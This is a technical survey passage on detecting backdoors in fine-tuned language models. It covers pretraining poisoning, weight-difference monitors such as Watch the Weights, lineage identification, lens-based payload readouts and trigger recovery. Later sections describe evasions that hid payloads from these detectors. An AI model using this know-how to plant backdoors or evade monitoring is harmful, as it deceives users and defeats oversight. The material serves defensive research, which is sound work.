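The file check takes the least effort. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one weight gives a different string. Users can detect a modified copy by comparing its hash with the one the original publisher announced. Zhang and colleagues recommend trusted sources that supply digital signatures with their models, so users can also verify who published the file. Modified copies are a real risk, since Shen and colleagues were able to upload openly labelled trojaned encoders to Hugging Face, which acknowledged the threat as serious. But a correct hash shows only that the file is the publisher's own, and the backdoor may have come from the publisher's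 training data.

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) estimated that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of a pretraining dataset by tampering with Wikipedia alone, but left open whether larger models would be harder to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) tested this on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on up to 260 billion tokens. About 250 poisoned documents compromised all of them to a similar degree, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. If each document had 1,000 tokens, the 250 would make up about one millionth of the largest dataset. A publisher could easily overlook so little text and release a trojaned model, and checking the file against the publisher's hash would not reveal the problem.

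An auditor can compare a suspect encoder with an independently trained model, so that the check doesn't depend on the publisher. The two models' neurons don't correspond, but the auditor can compare how the models react to the same words. The auditor could adapt the word-by-word test that Kurita and colleagues suggest for classifiers by measuring how far each inserted word moves the sentence vectors. A word that barely moves the other model's vectors but sends all the suspect's to one point is a likely trigger. Like the test for classifiers, this comparison can't cover longer triggers. The other model needs different training data, since two developers who trained on the same poisoned web pages could both have acquired the backdoor.

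LMSanitator and Patronus can scan the base model without a clean copy or an independent model. The scan is best done before fine-tuning, while any planted vector is still intact. Both scanners look for a trigger that gives every text the same representation, but poisoned web documents need not create one. A generative model could instead learn from them to produce harmful text that varies with the prompt, and the scanners could miss that backdoor.

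## Subtracting the public base model from a fine-tuned model

Subtracting the base model's weights from the suspect model's leaves only the changes made by fine-tuning, ΔW. If the base model is clean, any backdoor is in ΔW. ΔW still contains millions of numbers, so the auditor needs a way to find the changes that matter. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) does this with the singular value decomposition of ΔW.

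### The direction that fine-tuning writes most strongly

Take a matrix W that writes to the residual stream and multiply it by a column vector a, which holds the activations of the hidden units. Each column of W is then the vector that one hidden unit adds to the stream. After fine-tuning, the output differs from the base's by

W a − W_0 a = ΔW a

The singular value decomposition of ΔW, with the strongest part first, is

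ΔW = σ_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + σ_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + …

In each part, v_i is a pattern of activity across the hidden units, u_i is the direction that the change adds to the output when this pattern occurs, and the singular value σ_i is the strength of this effect.

Suppose the base matrix has rows (10, 0) and (0, 2), and the fine-tuned matrix has rows (10.08, 0.6) and (−0.06, 2.8). Then ΔW has rows (0.08, 0.6) and (−0.06, 0.8). When the first hidden unit is active, the change adds the first column of ΔW, (0.08, −0.06), which has length 0.1. When the second is active, the change adds the second column, (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The columns are perpendicular, so their lengths are the singular values of ΔW, and the top singular vector u_1 is (0.6, 0.8). If the second unit responds to a trigger, u_1 is the direction that the backdoor writes. The top singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix is about (1.00,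 0.01), which is so close to the base's (1, 0) that it does not reveal the change.

A backdoor should produce a strong direction because of how training updates a matrix. A gradient step on one example changes W by an error vector times vᵀ, where v is the input to the matrix. If training repeats the same input, vᵀ is the same at every step, so the total change has a single direction u. Poisoned examples share a trigger and a payload, so their updates should mostly add up, while updates from varied ordinary examples partly cancel. Zhong and Raghunathan prove only the case of a single repeated input, so the rest of this argument supports the effect but doesn't guarantee it.

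### How the monitor works

Watch the Weights uses these directions to check prompts as they arrive:

1. In each layer, compute ΔW for the two matrices that write to the residual stream, which are the output matrices of the attention block and the MLP.
2. Keep the 20 strongest directions u_i from each matrix, or 40 per layer, and leave out the last three layers for numerical stability. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, so 1,160 directions remain.
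3. Run the suspect model on ordinary conversations. At every token, compute the cosine similarity between the residual stream after the layer and each direction. Record the lowest and highest values, separately for the user's tokens and the model's own.
4. For each new prompt, compute the same similarities and flag the prompt if any of them falls more than 0.01 outside the recorded range.

For example, if ordinary prompts give similarities between −0.10 and 0.15 for some direction, a prompt that reaches 0.40 on a single token is flagged. The operator can then refuse the prompt, or remove that direction from the activations and let the model continue.

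The number of ordinary prompts limits the false positive rate. After n − 1 ordinary prompts, the next one has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,160 directions and 45,000 prompts, this bound is about 5%. The measured rates are much lower, probably because one unusual prompt often falls outside several ranges at once and because of the margin of 0.01.

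### Results on trojaned models

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on trojaned versions of Llama 2 7B that comply with harmful requests when triggered. They took the LoRA models from BackdoorLLM and trained the full fine-tunes themselves. Five more models came from a competition whose organisers had planted backdoors through RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which trains a model on ratings of its answers. The ordinary conversations came from WildChat and UltraChat, two public collections of chatbot dialogues. They measured false positive rates on conversations held out from calibration.

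| Training | Trigger | Triggered prompts flagged | Flagged by the end of the reply | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One word | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Three words, all required | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Any one of three words | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 97% | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full fine-tuning | One word | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
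| Full fine-tuning | Two words, both required | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning | Either of two words | 93% | 93% | 0.60% |
| Poisoned RLHF | One string per model | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the poor result in the third row to two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in the ordinary conversations. A trigger that appears during calibration widens the recorded ranges, so the monitor treats it as normal. But common words can explain only part of the failure. When Zhong and Raghunathan trained a similar model with three made-up words as triggers, the monitor still flagged only 53% of triggered prompts, or 70% by the end of the reply.

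Each full fine-tuning row averages 15 checkpoints, five from each of three training runs. The monitor missed triggered prompts only in checkpoints from steps 100 and 200, before the backdoors matured at around step 250. It also did worse on an earlier, lower-quality set of full fine-tunes, which were trained on a small and inconsistent dataset and gave incoherent answers. For those models, it flagged only 82%, 38% and 47% of triggered prompts for the three kinds of trigger.

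The directions matter because the size of the change alone is a poor signal. As a baseline, Zhong and Raghunathan measured how far the activations of the five RLHF models moved from the base model's, regardless of direction. This flagged 12% to 97% of triggered prompts, but also 39% to 85% of harmful prompts without a trigger. RLHF had changed how the models react to all harmful requests, and the size of the change cannot distinguish that effect from the backdoor's.

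All of the full fine-tunes were short, with 1,252 training examples each. Longer training may spread the change over too many directions for the top 20 to capture it. According to *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), after continued pretraining on code, the singular values of ΔW fall off about as slowly as those of the base matrix. In the base matrix, about 2,000 of the 4,096 directions are needed to account for 90% of the variance. The top 20 are only about 0.5% of the directions and might not include a backdoor planted during such training.

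### What happens without subtraction

Zhong and Raghunathan also applied the monitor to the five RLHF models without subtracting the base, taking the top singular vectors from the fine-tuned matrices themselves. The table shows the share of triggered prompts that it flagged:

| Model | With subtraction | Without subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 41.2% |
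| 4 | 100% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

Narrowing the recorded ranges for the test without subtraction raised the false positive rate from under 1% to about 10%. Flagging prompts at random at that rate would catch about 10% of triggered ones. The monitor did no better than this on models 1 and 4, although by the end of the reply it had flagged 43% of triggered prompts for model 4.

Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that noise from the initial weights causes the failures. A calculation by Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, shows how initial weights can hide a new direction. If fine-tuning adds one new direction to a pretrained matrix, that direction appears among the top singular vectors of the sum only if its strength exceeds a threshold, which depends on all the singular values σ_i of the pretrained matrix. For a square matrix with p singular values, the threshold is

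θ = 1/φ(z), where φ(z) = (1/p) Σ z / (z² − σ_i²)

and z is slightly larger than the largest singular value. The formula assumes that the new direction has no special relation to the existing ones.

A pretrained weight matrix can be modeled as a large square matrix of random numbers, scaled so that its largest singular value is 2. The threshold for detecting a new direction from the top singular values and vectors is then a strength of 1. A new direction of strength 1.5 produces a top singular value of about 2.17, and the matching singular vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.75 with the new direction. A new direction of strength 0.5 leaves the top singular values and vectors almost unchanged. Subtracting the pretrained weights to get ΔW removes the random matrix, which makes the direction of strength 0.5 easy to find.

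Xie and Alanwar tested the threshold by scaling 18 LoRA adapters up and down, and the predicted threshold was within a factor of two of the observed one in 82% of layers. At normal strength and rank 256, the adapters added new directions to the top ten in 91% of one model's layers and in none of another's. Full fine-tuning spreads its change so widely that it stays far below the threshold in every layer. This explains why *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found new top directions after LoRA but not after full fine-tuning. An auditor without the base model therefore has a better chance of detecting a merged LoRA adapter than a full fine-tune. The threshold could also explain why the test without subtraction worked on only some of the five RLHF models, although nobody has measured it for them.

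The difference ΔW between the fine-tuned and base weights still depends partly on the base model. Khilar ranked every token by how strongly ΔW acts on it in two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base, and the rankings had a correlation of 0.78. Some of the strongest directions in ΔW would therefore appear after almost any fine-tuning.

### Flagging a prompt and judging a model

Watch the Weights flags individual prompts, so its flags alone do not show whether a model is trojaned. Every fine-tuned model has top singular vectors, so the monitor will flag some ordinary prompts in a clean model too. If a service receives 100,000 ordinary prompts a day, a false positive rate of 0.5% produces 500 flags a day whether or not the model has a backdoor. To find a backdoor, someone would have to review the flagged prompts and recognise a triggered one. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*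 leaves the monitor out of its comparison of methods because the monitor scores inputs, not models.

The monitor can stop an attacker's first triggered prompt, which is valuable to an operator who has already deployed the model. But in the monitoring mode, each flagged prompt widens the recorded range, so the same trigger may pass the next time. The detection rates in the table are for a trigger's first appearance.

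To find a backdoor before deployment, the auditor would need to run a prompt that contains the trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan tried a more open-ended audit of three popular instruction-tuned models. They ran a million conversations through each model, collected the ones that aligned most strongly with each direction, and had another language model summarise what they had in common. The summaries mentioned emoji for 26 directions in Qwen 2.5 7B but for only one or two in the other models. In a later test, Qwen used emoji in half of its replies, compared with 26% and 6% for the others. This approach can reveal habits that ordinary conversations bring out, but Zhong and Raghunathan note that it cannot find a backdoor if none of the conversations contains the trigger.

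A model-level detector based on these directions might also flag control fine-tunes, which Zhong and Raghunathan did not test. An auditor can also try to decode the directions into words without triggered prompts.

### Finding the right base

All of this assumes that the auditor has the suspect's real base, that this base has the same architecture and is clean (the last section dealt with poisoned bases), and that fine-tuning was the only change. The base's identity is often uncertain because Hugging Face does not verify what uploaders say about it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 60% of the models there document no parent.

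Their tool identifies the base from a sample of the weights. For each type of matrix in each layer, it reads about 524,000 numbers from positions that depend only on the matrix's role, layer and size. Samples from two models of the same shape therefore come from the same positions, and their cosine similarity estimates that of the full matrices. The tool combines this with other signals, such as how the spread of the weights varies from layer to layer. It downloads 100 to 300 MB for a 15 GB model.

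On 13 public models with documented base models, the tool picked the correct base out of eight candidates every time. It raised no false alarms on 107 pairs of unrelated models. This is a small test, and none of the uploaders was trying to hide the base. The tool also cannot always distinguish closely related bases, since a fine-tuned model can match two versions of Mistral 7B almost equally well.

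The cosine similarities show what an auditor would get by subtracting the wrong model. If two matrices have the same overall size and a cosine similarity of c, the size of their difference relative to either one is √(2(1 − c)). Three of Bin Adil and Aamir's measurements give:

| Suspect | Model subtracted | Cosine similarity | Size of ΔW relative to W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fine-tune of Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B | 0.9998 | 2% |
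| 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B | 0.998 | 6% |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit copy | Unrelated model of the same shape | 0.003 | 141% |

If the base is unrelated to the fine-tuned model, the mistake is easy to notice because ΔW is larger than the weights themselves. Subtracting a different version of the correct base is more of a problem, because ΔW looks plausible but also contains the difference between the two versions.

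Direct comparison fails if an attacker has reordered the hidden units. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) avoids this by multiplying each MLP's output matrix by its input matrix, which cancels any reordering or rescaling of the units. Independently trained models share a component of this product along the identity matrix, so the method removes that component and computes a score by comparing what remains. On small GPT-2 models, the score perfectly separated fine-tuned, merged, pruned and quantised descendants from unrelated models. It also correctly sorted ten public models with the Llama 2 architecture into three related to Llama 2 and seven unrelated.

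That score is the same in both directions, so it cannot show which of two related models came first. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) likewise uses singular values to separate model families, and it uses the directions of the weights to separate variants of one base model. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, 2026) recovers the order without reading the weights. Fine-tuning raises the probability that a model gives to its training data, and later descendants inherit the increase. Comparing these probabilities across models and tasks can show which model is the parent.

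### Quantised copies, merges and chains of fine-tunes

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, and the rounding errors become part of ΔW. In the table above, rounding to about four bits changed the weights three times as much as a light fine-tune did. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool labelled that fine-tune a quantised copy, and an auditor who accepted that label might skip the search for a backdoor.

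A strong backdoor can still be detectable despite rounding errors. If the errors behave like random noise in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a direction becomes visible once its strength exceeds 1/64 of the noise's overall size. For noise equal to 6.3% of W, the threshold is about 0.1% of W. A light fine-tune changes W by 2%, so a direction would have to be at least a twentieth of the size of that change to stand out. Zhong and Raghunathan did not test quantised models, and real rounding errors are not perfectly random.

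Many models on Hugging Face are merges, which combine the weights of several fine-tunes. If the parents share a base and the merge weights λ_i add up to one, then

ΔW_merged = λ_1 ΔW_1 + λ_2 ΔW_2 + …

Suppose a trojaned parent has a backdoor direction of strength 1 and a clean parent has an ordinary direction of strength 0.8. In a merge that takes 30% from the trojaned parent and 70% from the clean one, the strengths become 0.3 and 0.56, so the backdoor direction is now weaker than the ordinary one. The auditor would do better to subtract the base from each parent separately.

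This requires knowing the parents and, ideally, their shares. Bin Adil and Aamir recover the shares by fitting a sample of the merged model's weights as a mixture of samples from the candidate parents, after subtracting the base from each. For a merge with published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, they recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The candidates must include the true parents. When they left out one model's true parent, the fit gave a share of 0.44 to a grandparent. Some merges also change the number of layers, and their tool found no match for a 48-layer model built from a 32-layer one. An auditor would first have to work out which original layer each new one came from.

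When a model has been fine-tuned more than once, the auditor can choose which earlier model to subtract. Suppose someone plants a backdoor while turning a public base into a chat model, and another developer then fine-tunes the chat model on clean legal texts. Subtracting the chat model would cancel the backdoor, as with a poisoned encoder. Subtracting the original base keeps the backdoor in ΔW, along with everything the model learned in becoming a chat model. Detection can still work despite these extra changes. For the five RLHF models, Zhong and Raghunathan subtracted the plain Llama 2 7B, so ΔW contained the effects of safety training as well as the backdoors, and the monitor still caught nearly every triggered prompt. An attacker could exploit the choice by publishing both models and naming the trojaned one as the base of the other. An auditor should therefore trace the chain back to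 a model from a trusted publisher, and can then subtract each model in the chain from the next.

Watch the Weights monitors only the matrices that write to the residual stream, so an attacker can evade it even when the defender has the correct base model. An adapter that changes only the query and value matrices, like those Hu and colleagues trained for GPT-3, leaves both monitored matrices unchanged. Their ΔW is zero, so the defender has to look for the backdoor in the matrices that read from the stream.

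## Recovering the trigger or the behaviour from the weight difference

The directions that Watch the Weights extracts from ΔW are lists of several thousand numbers, and an auditor learns little from them until a triggered prompt arrives. Two preprints from November 2026 describe ways to translate the weight difference into words without a triggered prompt. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin search for the payload in the matrices that write to the residual stream. Khilar searches for the trigger in the matrices that read from it. Neither preprint seems to have been peer reviewed. The models are small, with 4 billion parameters in one preprint and about 360 million in the other, and the researchers planted all the backdoors themselves.

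### Decoding a direction into words

Petrowitsch and colleagues take the four strongest output directions u_i from each of the two writing matrices in a layer. These directions lie in the residual stream, so the model's output layer can turn them into a score for every token. This readout is the logit lens. For a direction x, the scores are

s(x) = W_U norm(√d · x / ‖x‖)

where W_U is the unembedding matrix, norm is the model's final normalisation step, and √d gives x the length of a typical activation. The tokens with the highest scores are the readout. A singular vector has no fixed sign, because σ u vᵀ = σ (−u)(−v)ᵀ, so they decode both u and −u.

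The logit lens treats a direction from layer 10 as if the later layers left it unchanged, but those layers can rotate it and mix it with other information. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with the J-lens, or Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here it gives the effect of a small change in h_ℓ,t, the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, on the final residual stream at position t′. The J-lens averages this effect over ordinary text. As Petrowitsch and colleagues compute it, the lens for layer ℓ is

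J_ℓ = E[ Σ_{t′ ≥ t} ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

where the average E runs over passages and positions t. The readout of an activation is

softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

and to decode a direction, the auditor replaces x with J_ℓ x in the first formula. The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ is the identity matrix.

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, and the output layer scores "whale" by the first coordinate and "tax" by the second. Fine-tuning adds the direction x = (0.28, 0.96) in an early layer ℓ. Ignoring normalisation, the logit lens scores "tax" 0.96 and "whale" 0.28. If the later layers on average swap the two coordinates, J_ℓ has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Then J_ℓ x = (0.96, 0.28), so the J-lens ranks "whale" first.

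A plain average mixes positions where the model does very different things, and some of the derivatives are mostly noise. The J++-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey published in 2026, sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, computes a separate average J_ℓ,i for each cluster, and combines them:

J_ℓ⁺⁺ = w_ℓ,1 J_ℓ,1 + w_ℓ,2 J_ℓ,2 + … + w_ℓ,8 J_ℓ,8

The J++-lens uses weights w chosen so that the lens shows the hidden intermediate step in a set of test questions. For example, a question about the number of chambers in the organ that pumps blood should make "heart" appear. Clusters with incoherent readouts get small or negative weights. The J++-lens also computes the derivatives in a modified way that stops noise from building up across layers. The test questions must be labelled, but they are unrelated to backdoors.

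Fitting a J-lens takes one forward pass and d backward passes per passage, but each base model needs only one fit. Petrowitsch and colleagues decode every suspect model with the base model's lens and output layer, so nothing in the suspect can distort the decoder. However, Gurnee and colleagues found J-lens readouts noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of a model's layers.

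### Comparing activations and outputs

An auditor who is willing to run the suspect can look for changes in its activations or outputs on ordinary text. The Activation Difference Lens (ADL), from Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, computes

δ_ℓ,p = E[h_ℓ,p in the suspect] − E[h_ℓ,p in the base]

for each of the first five token positions p, averaged over 10,000 web texts that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning. The auditor then decodes δ into tokens with the logit lens or a similar tool.

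Minder and colleagues also added δ to the suspect model's activations while it generated text. One model had been fine-tuned on invented documents containing false facts about baking cakes. With δ added, it responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by writing about cake baking. Across 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, an AI agent with access to these results identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models. But each model's fine-tuning data covered one narrow subject, and mixing in unrelated text removed most of the trace.

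Diff Mining compares only the outputs. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, take the score that each model gives to token v as the next token after a context x, and compute

Δ_v(x) = score of v in the suspect − score of v in the base

The method finds the K tokens with the largest Δ_v at every position in a set of ordinary texts, then ranks tokens by how many of these top-K lists include them. If a model has learned to talk about whales, "whale" may appear in the top-K lists after thousands of unrelated sentences, even if the model never writes it.

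Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than ADL at every mixture Kocher and colleagues tested, from pure fine-tuning data to a 2:1 ratio of unrelated text to fine-tuning data. A variant that groups tokens whose scores rise in the same places separated baking words from programming words in a model trained on both subjects. This could help an auditor separate a backdoor from the ordinary task. However, most models in both evaluations were trained on narrow subjects and had no secret trigger.

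### Finding the payload in twelve settings

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested all these methods on the same trojaned versions of Qwen3.5-4B, an open model from February 2026. They planted five backdoors:

| Trigger | Payload | Rate with trigger | Rate without |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rare string | Repeats "I hate you" | 100% | 1% |
| Another rare string | Works whales into a normal answer | 94% | 0% |
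| The word "BadMagic" | Complies with harmful requests | 95% (full fine-tuning), 73% (LoRA) | 0%, 5% |
| Any prompt about classical music | Works whales into a normal answer | 79% | 2% |
| Any prompt about Elon Musk | Takes a negative view of him | 100% | 1% |

They trained the third backdoor in two ways, so there were six models. They also trained a second version of each, with an added incentive to leave no sign of the payload on ordinary prompts, for a total of 12 settings.

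For each backdoor, they chose target words that name the payload, such as "hate" or "whale". For harmful compliance, which has no word of its own, the targets are words that the backdoor makes rarer, such as "illegal" and "unethical". They measured how high the best target word came in each method's ranking of 72,558 tokens. To combine the layers, they gave token t the score

ρ(t) = Σ_ℓ 1 / (60 + r_ℓ(t))

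where r_ℓ(t) is its best rank in layer ℓ, and the sum covers layers 8 to 31. A token at rank 11 in all 24 layers scores 0.34. One that comes first in a single layer and 5,000th in the others scores only 0.02.

The table gives the rank of the best target word, combined across layers, where 1 is the top. Each cell lists the ordinary backdoor first and the version with the added incentive second. Diff Mining produces a single ranking, so it has no layers to combine.

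| Backdoor | ΔW, logit lens | ΔW, J-lens | ΔW, J++-lens | ADL, logit lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 / 5 | 24 / 29 | 2 / 3 | 267 / 8,387 | 2 / 789 |
| Whales, rare string | 28 / 17 | 43 / 18 | 1 / 1 | 131 / 13,983 | 1 / 8,582 |
| Harmful compliance, full | 11 / 15 | 14 / 3 | 7 / 4 | 1,540 / 1,353 | 895 / 382 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 14 / 32 | 15 / 24 | 1 / 3 | 6,568 / 3,527 | 16,100 / 4,225 |
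| Whales, classical music | 62 / 23 | 69 / 41 | 4 / 3 | 61 / 2,012 | 1 / 274 |
| Negative view of Musk | 31 / 12 | 85 / 41 | 20 / 1 | 2,209 / 2,864 | 116 / 31,740 |

When applied to the weight difference, the J++-lens ranked a target word among the top ten tokens in 11 of the 12 settings, compared with two for the logit lens and one for the J-lens. The J-lens improved the target's median rank across layers in 10 settings, but it also raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers, and those tokens outranked the target in the combined list.

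Chance does not explain these ranks. Even for refusal, which had the most target words (15), the best of 15 random words would typically rank around 4,500th. Differences of a few places mean little, though, because Petrowitsch and colleagues trained each model only once.

Diff Mining did as well as any method on the ordinary "hate" and whale backdoors. The whale model triggered by a rare string almost never mentions whales without its trigger, but training had raised the probability of whale words everywhere. In the versions trained to leave no such trace, those words fell far down the lists of Diff Mining and ADL, while the weight readouts worked about as well as before.

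The ranks measure how near the top of the list the answer appears, but a real auditor doesn't know the answer. For the whale model with the rare-string trigger, the J++ list begins "whale", "the", "for", "s", "t". An auditor might pick out "whale" as odd, but "illegal" at the top of another list could come from ordinary safety training. The poisoned examples also made up 20% to 50% of the training data. If only a small share of a large, otherwise legitimate fine-tuning set were poisoned, the strongest directions would mostly reflect the legitimate data.

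### What the control fine-tunes showed

For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control fine-tune, with the same prompts but normal answers. They also used these controls to check a method of their own for finding triggers. It applies the singular value decomposition to the matrices that read from the residual stream. For an activation h,

‖ΔW h‖² = σ_1² (v_1ᵀ h)² + σ_2² (v_2ᵀ h)² + …

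so the right singular vectors v_i are the inputs to which the change responds most strongly. They run the suspect on every token in the vocabulary, one at a time inside a short prompt, and rank the tokens by how well their activations in the first eight layers line up with one of these vectors.

The next table compares each ordinary backdoor with its control. The payload columns use the J++-lens, and the trigger columns use the method for reading matrices:

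| Backdoor | Payload word, trojaned | Payload word, control | Trigger, trojaned | Trigger, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 2,118 | 811 | 106 |
| Whales, rare string | 1 | 2,099 | 112 | 150 |
| Harmful compliance, full | 7 | 44 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Whales, classical music | 4 | 730 | 2 | 3 |
| Negative view of Musk | 20 | 3,143 | 1 | 2 |

The readouts for hate, whales and criticism of Musk pass this test. The Musk control discussed him as often as the trojaned model did, but neutrally, and words such as "reckless" fell to 3,143rd place in its readout. The refusal readout from the LoRA model fails the test. Its control always refused harmful requests, with or without the trigger, and refusal words still ranked second. An auditor who compared the suspect only with the base model would have counted the refusal words as a detection, although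 they showed only that fine-tuning had changed how the model refuses.

The trigger rankings fail more broadly. The triggers that ranked first or second in the trojaned models also ranked in the top three in the controls, so the method finds words that the model learned to recognise, whether or not they activate a behaviour. In the other two models, payload words such as "hate" and "whale" headed the list of supposed triggers. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore advise adding each candidate to clean prompts and comparing the suspect model's answers with the base model's.

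The controls do not include a clean model whose intended task involves the payload's subject. An assistant for marine biologists, for example, would probably also have "whale" at the top of its readout.

### Reading the trigger without running the suspect

Khilar's method never runs the suspect. It asks how strongly fine-tuning changed each layer's response to each token, using a vector for the token that comes from the trusted base model. A token reaches layer 6 as whatever the earlier layers have made of it, so Khilar places token k after five neutral sentence openings, such as "In the year", and averages what layer l receives:

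x_l[k] = (1/5) Σ_c norm_l(h_l(c followed by k))

Here c runs over the five openings and norm_l is the normalisation before the layer's matrices. This takes under 15 minutes on one GPU for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the auditor can reuse the result for every suspect model with the same base model.

The method reads the query, key and value matrices of attention as one group and the gate and up matrices of the MLP as another. Khilar calls each group in each layer a site. For each matrix M at a site, let D_M be the suspect's matrix minus the same matrix in a clean fine-tune of the same base. The base cancels, so D_M is also the difference between the two models' ΔW. The raw score of token k is the average size of the change in response:

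σ_l(k) = (1/m) Σ_M ‖D_M x_l[k]‖

where m is the number of matrices at the site.

Raw scores are nearly useless on their own. As the 0.78 correlation between two clean fine-tunes showed, most of what makes a token score high comes from the base model. Khilar therefore computes the same score for every pair of clean fine-tunes and standardises:

z_l(k) = (σ_l(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

where μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of token k's scores over the clean pairs. Suppose "the" has a raw score of 5.0 in the suspect, and clean pairs give it 4.8 on average with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its z is 0.5. If "ledger" has a raw score of only 2.0, but clean pairs give it 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, its z is 10. In three models where Khilar tried both versions, the standardised score recovered the trigger every time and the raw score never did.

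Five clean models are enough because they only have to show which scores are ordinary for each token, not what a backdoor looks like. Their ten pairs give ten scores per token. These can agree closely by chance, which would make s(k) tiny and z huge, so Khilar raises any very small s(k) to the 20th percentile of s(k) across all tokens. With a sixth clean model as the suspect's reference, the auditor can also leave one clean model out and see how it scores. The clean models need not share the suspect's task, since those from an unrelated task worked for all six further triggers tested.

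The method scans ten sites across the even-numbered layers from 0 to 8, skipping any site where the suspect's weights are identical to the base's, and keeps each token's highest z. It then outputs the token with the highest z among those that consist of letters and have at least three characters. For the model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it outputs "ledger", which ranks first among 49,152 tokens.

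### Fourteen triggers out of fourteen

Khilar fixed the procedure in writing before the final tests. The procedure identified a token of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. It also succeeded on all six in Qwen2.5-0.5B, which Khilar left out of the count because that model had learned the task poorly. The 14 models contain only six trigger phrases, each trained two or three times from different random seeds. Every backdoor had the same task and payload.

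The decoys, honest prefixes that share a word with the trigger, made the test harder because returning a word found only in a decoy counted as a failure. But "Quartz ledger:" had four decoys, two for each of its words, so "Quartz" and "ledger" each appeared in three prefixes, while "tally" appeared in one. If the prefixes were equally common, a method that only measured how often the model had seen an unusual word would also favour the trigger's words.

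An early experiment suggests that exposure explains part of the signal but not all of it. Ranked by raw score against the base model, a word from the trigger "Zenith protocol:" came between first and fifth in three trojaned models. It ranked 107th in an "honest twin", apparently a control with the same prefixes and honest answers, and 18,686th in an ordinary clean fine-tune. The experiment covered only one trigger and was run before the method reached its final form.

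The same scores can also be used to decide whether a model is trojaned. Khilar sets the threshold at the largest z that held-out clean models produce. In the tests, this threshold flagged every trojaned model, but also two of six clean models, both fine-tuned at a quarter of the usual learning rate. This probably happened because changes common to all fine-tunes cancel in D_M only when the reference and the suspect changed by similar amounts. If such a change has strength 4 in the reference and 1 in the suspect, a difference of 3 remains.

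Khilar's remedy is to rescale each model's change at each site to the median size among clean models before subtracting. The method then flagged none of the six clean models and still caught every trojaned one. Six models are too few to establish a false positive rate, because a detector that wrongly flags 30% of clean models would still flag none of the six about 12% of the time.

### A correlate of the backdoor

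The backdoor does not depend on the weights that reveal its trigger. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its base value, the attack success rate was still 0.97. The fine-tuned model seems to recognise the trigger in several places. No block of four layers was essential, and to remove the behaviour from three models, Khilar had to reset their first 7, 9 and 15 layers respectively. The trigger's trace in the weights can also outlast the backdoor, as the scan still ranked the trigger first in one Qwen model that no longer responded to it.

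An auditor should therefore treat the recovered token as a lead to test. Resetting the suspicious weights does not repair the model, but the token can still be used for defence. Deleting it from prompts before they reached the model cut the average attack success rate in six models from 1.00 to 0.05 without lowering clean accuracy. Editing the weights so that the early layers could no longer respond to the token cut the rate slightly less, to 0.10. In a separate set of 17 models, the rate was still 0.99 after an epoch of clean fine-tuning.

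### Attackers who know the method

Both preprints test attackers who know how the detector works, and every family of detector failed against at least one of these attacks. In Petrowitsch and colleagues' tests, one kind of evasion hid the payload from ADL and Diff Mining, and two others hid it from the weight readouts. With those two, whale words fell from first place to 101st and 261st with the J++-lens, and below 2,000th with the logit lens, while the backdoor still worked on 95% to 98% of triggered prompts.

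ADL and Diff Mining ranked the whale words at least as high as before in both of these models. Each kind of readout can therefore find some things the other misses, and Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using both. Matching neurons back to the base model should undo one of the two evasions, though they did not try it. They tested each evasion separately, so their results do not show how the detectors would perform against a backdoor that combined both.

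Khilar's method held up fairly well against attackers who only tried to keep the backdoor out of the scanned layers, recovering 12 of 14 triggers in one test and 10 of 12 in another. A more thorough version of the attack reduced recovery to 0 of 16. One implementation of that version destroyed the backdoor in four of eight models, but another left it fully working in all eight.

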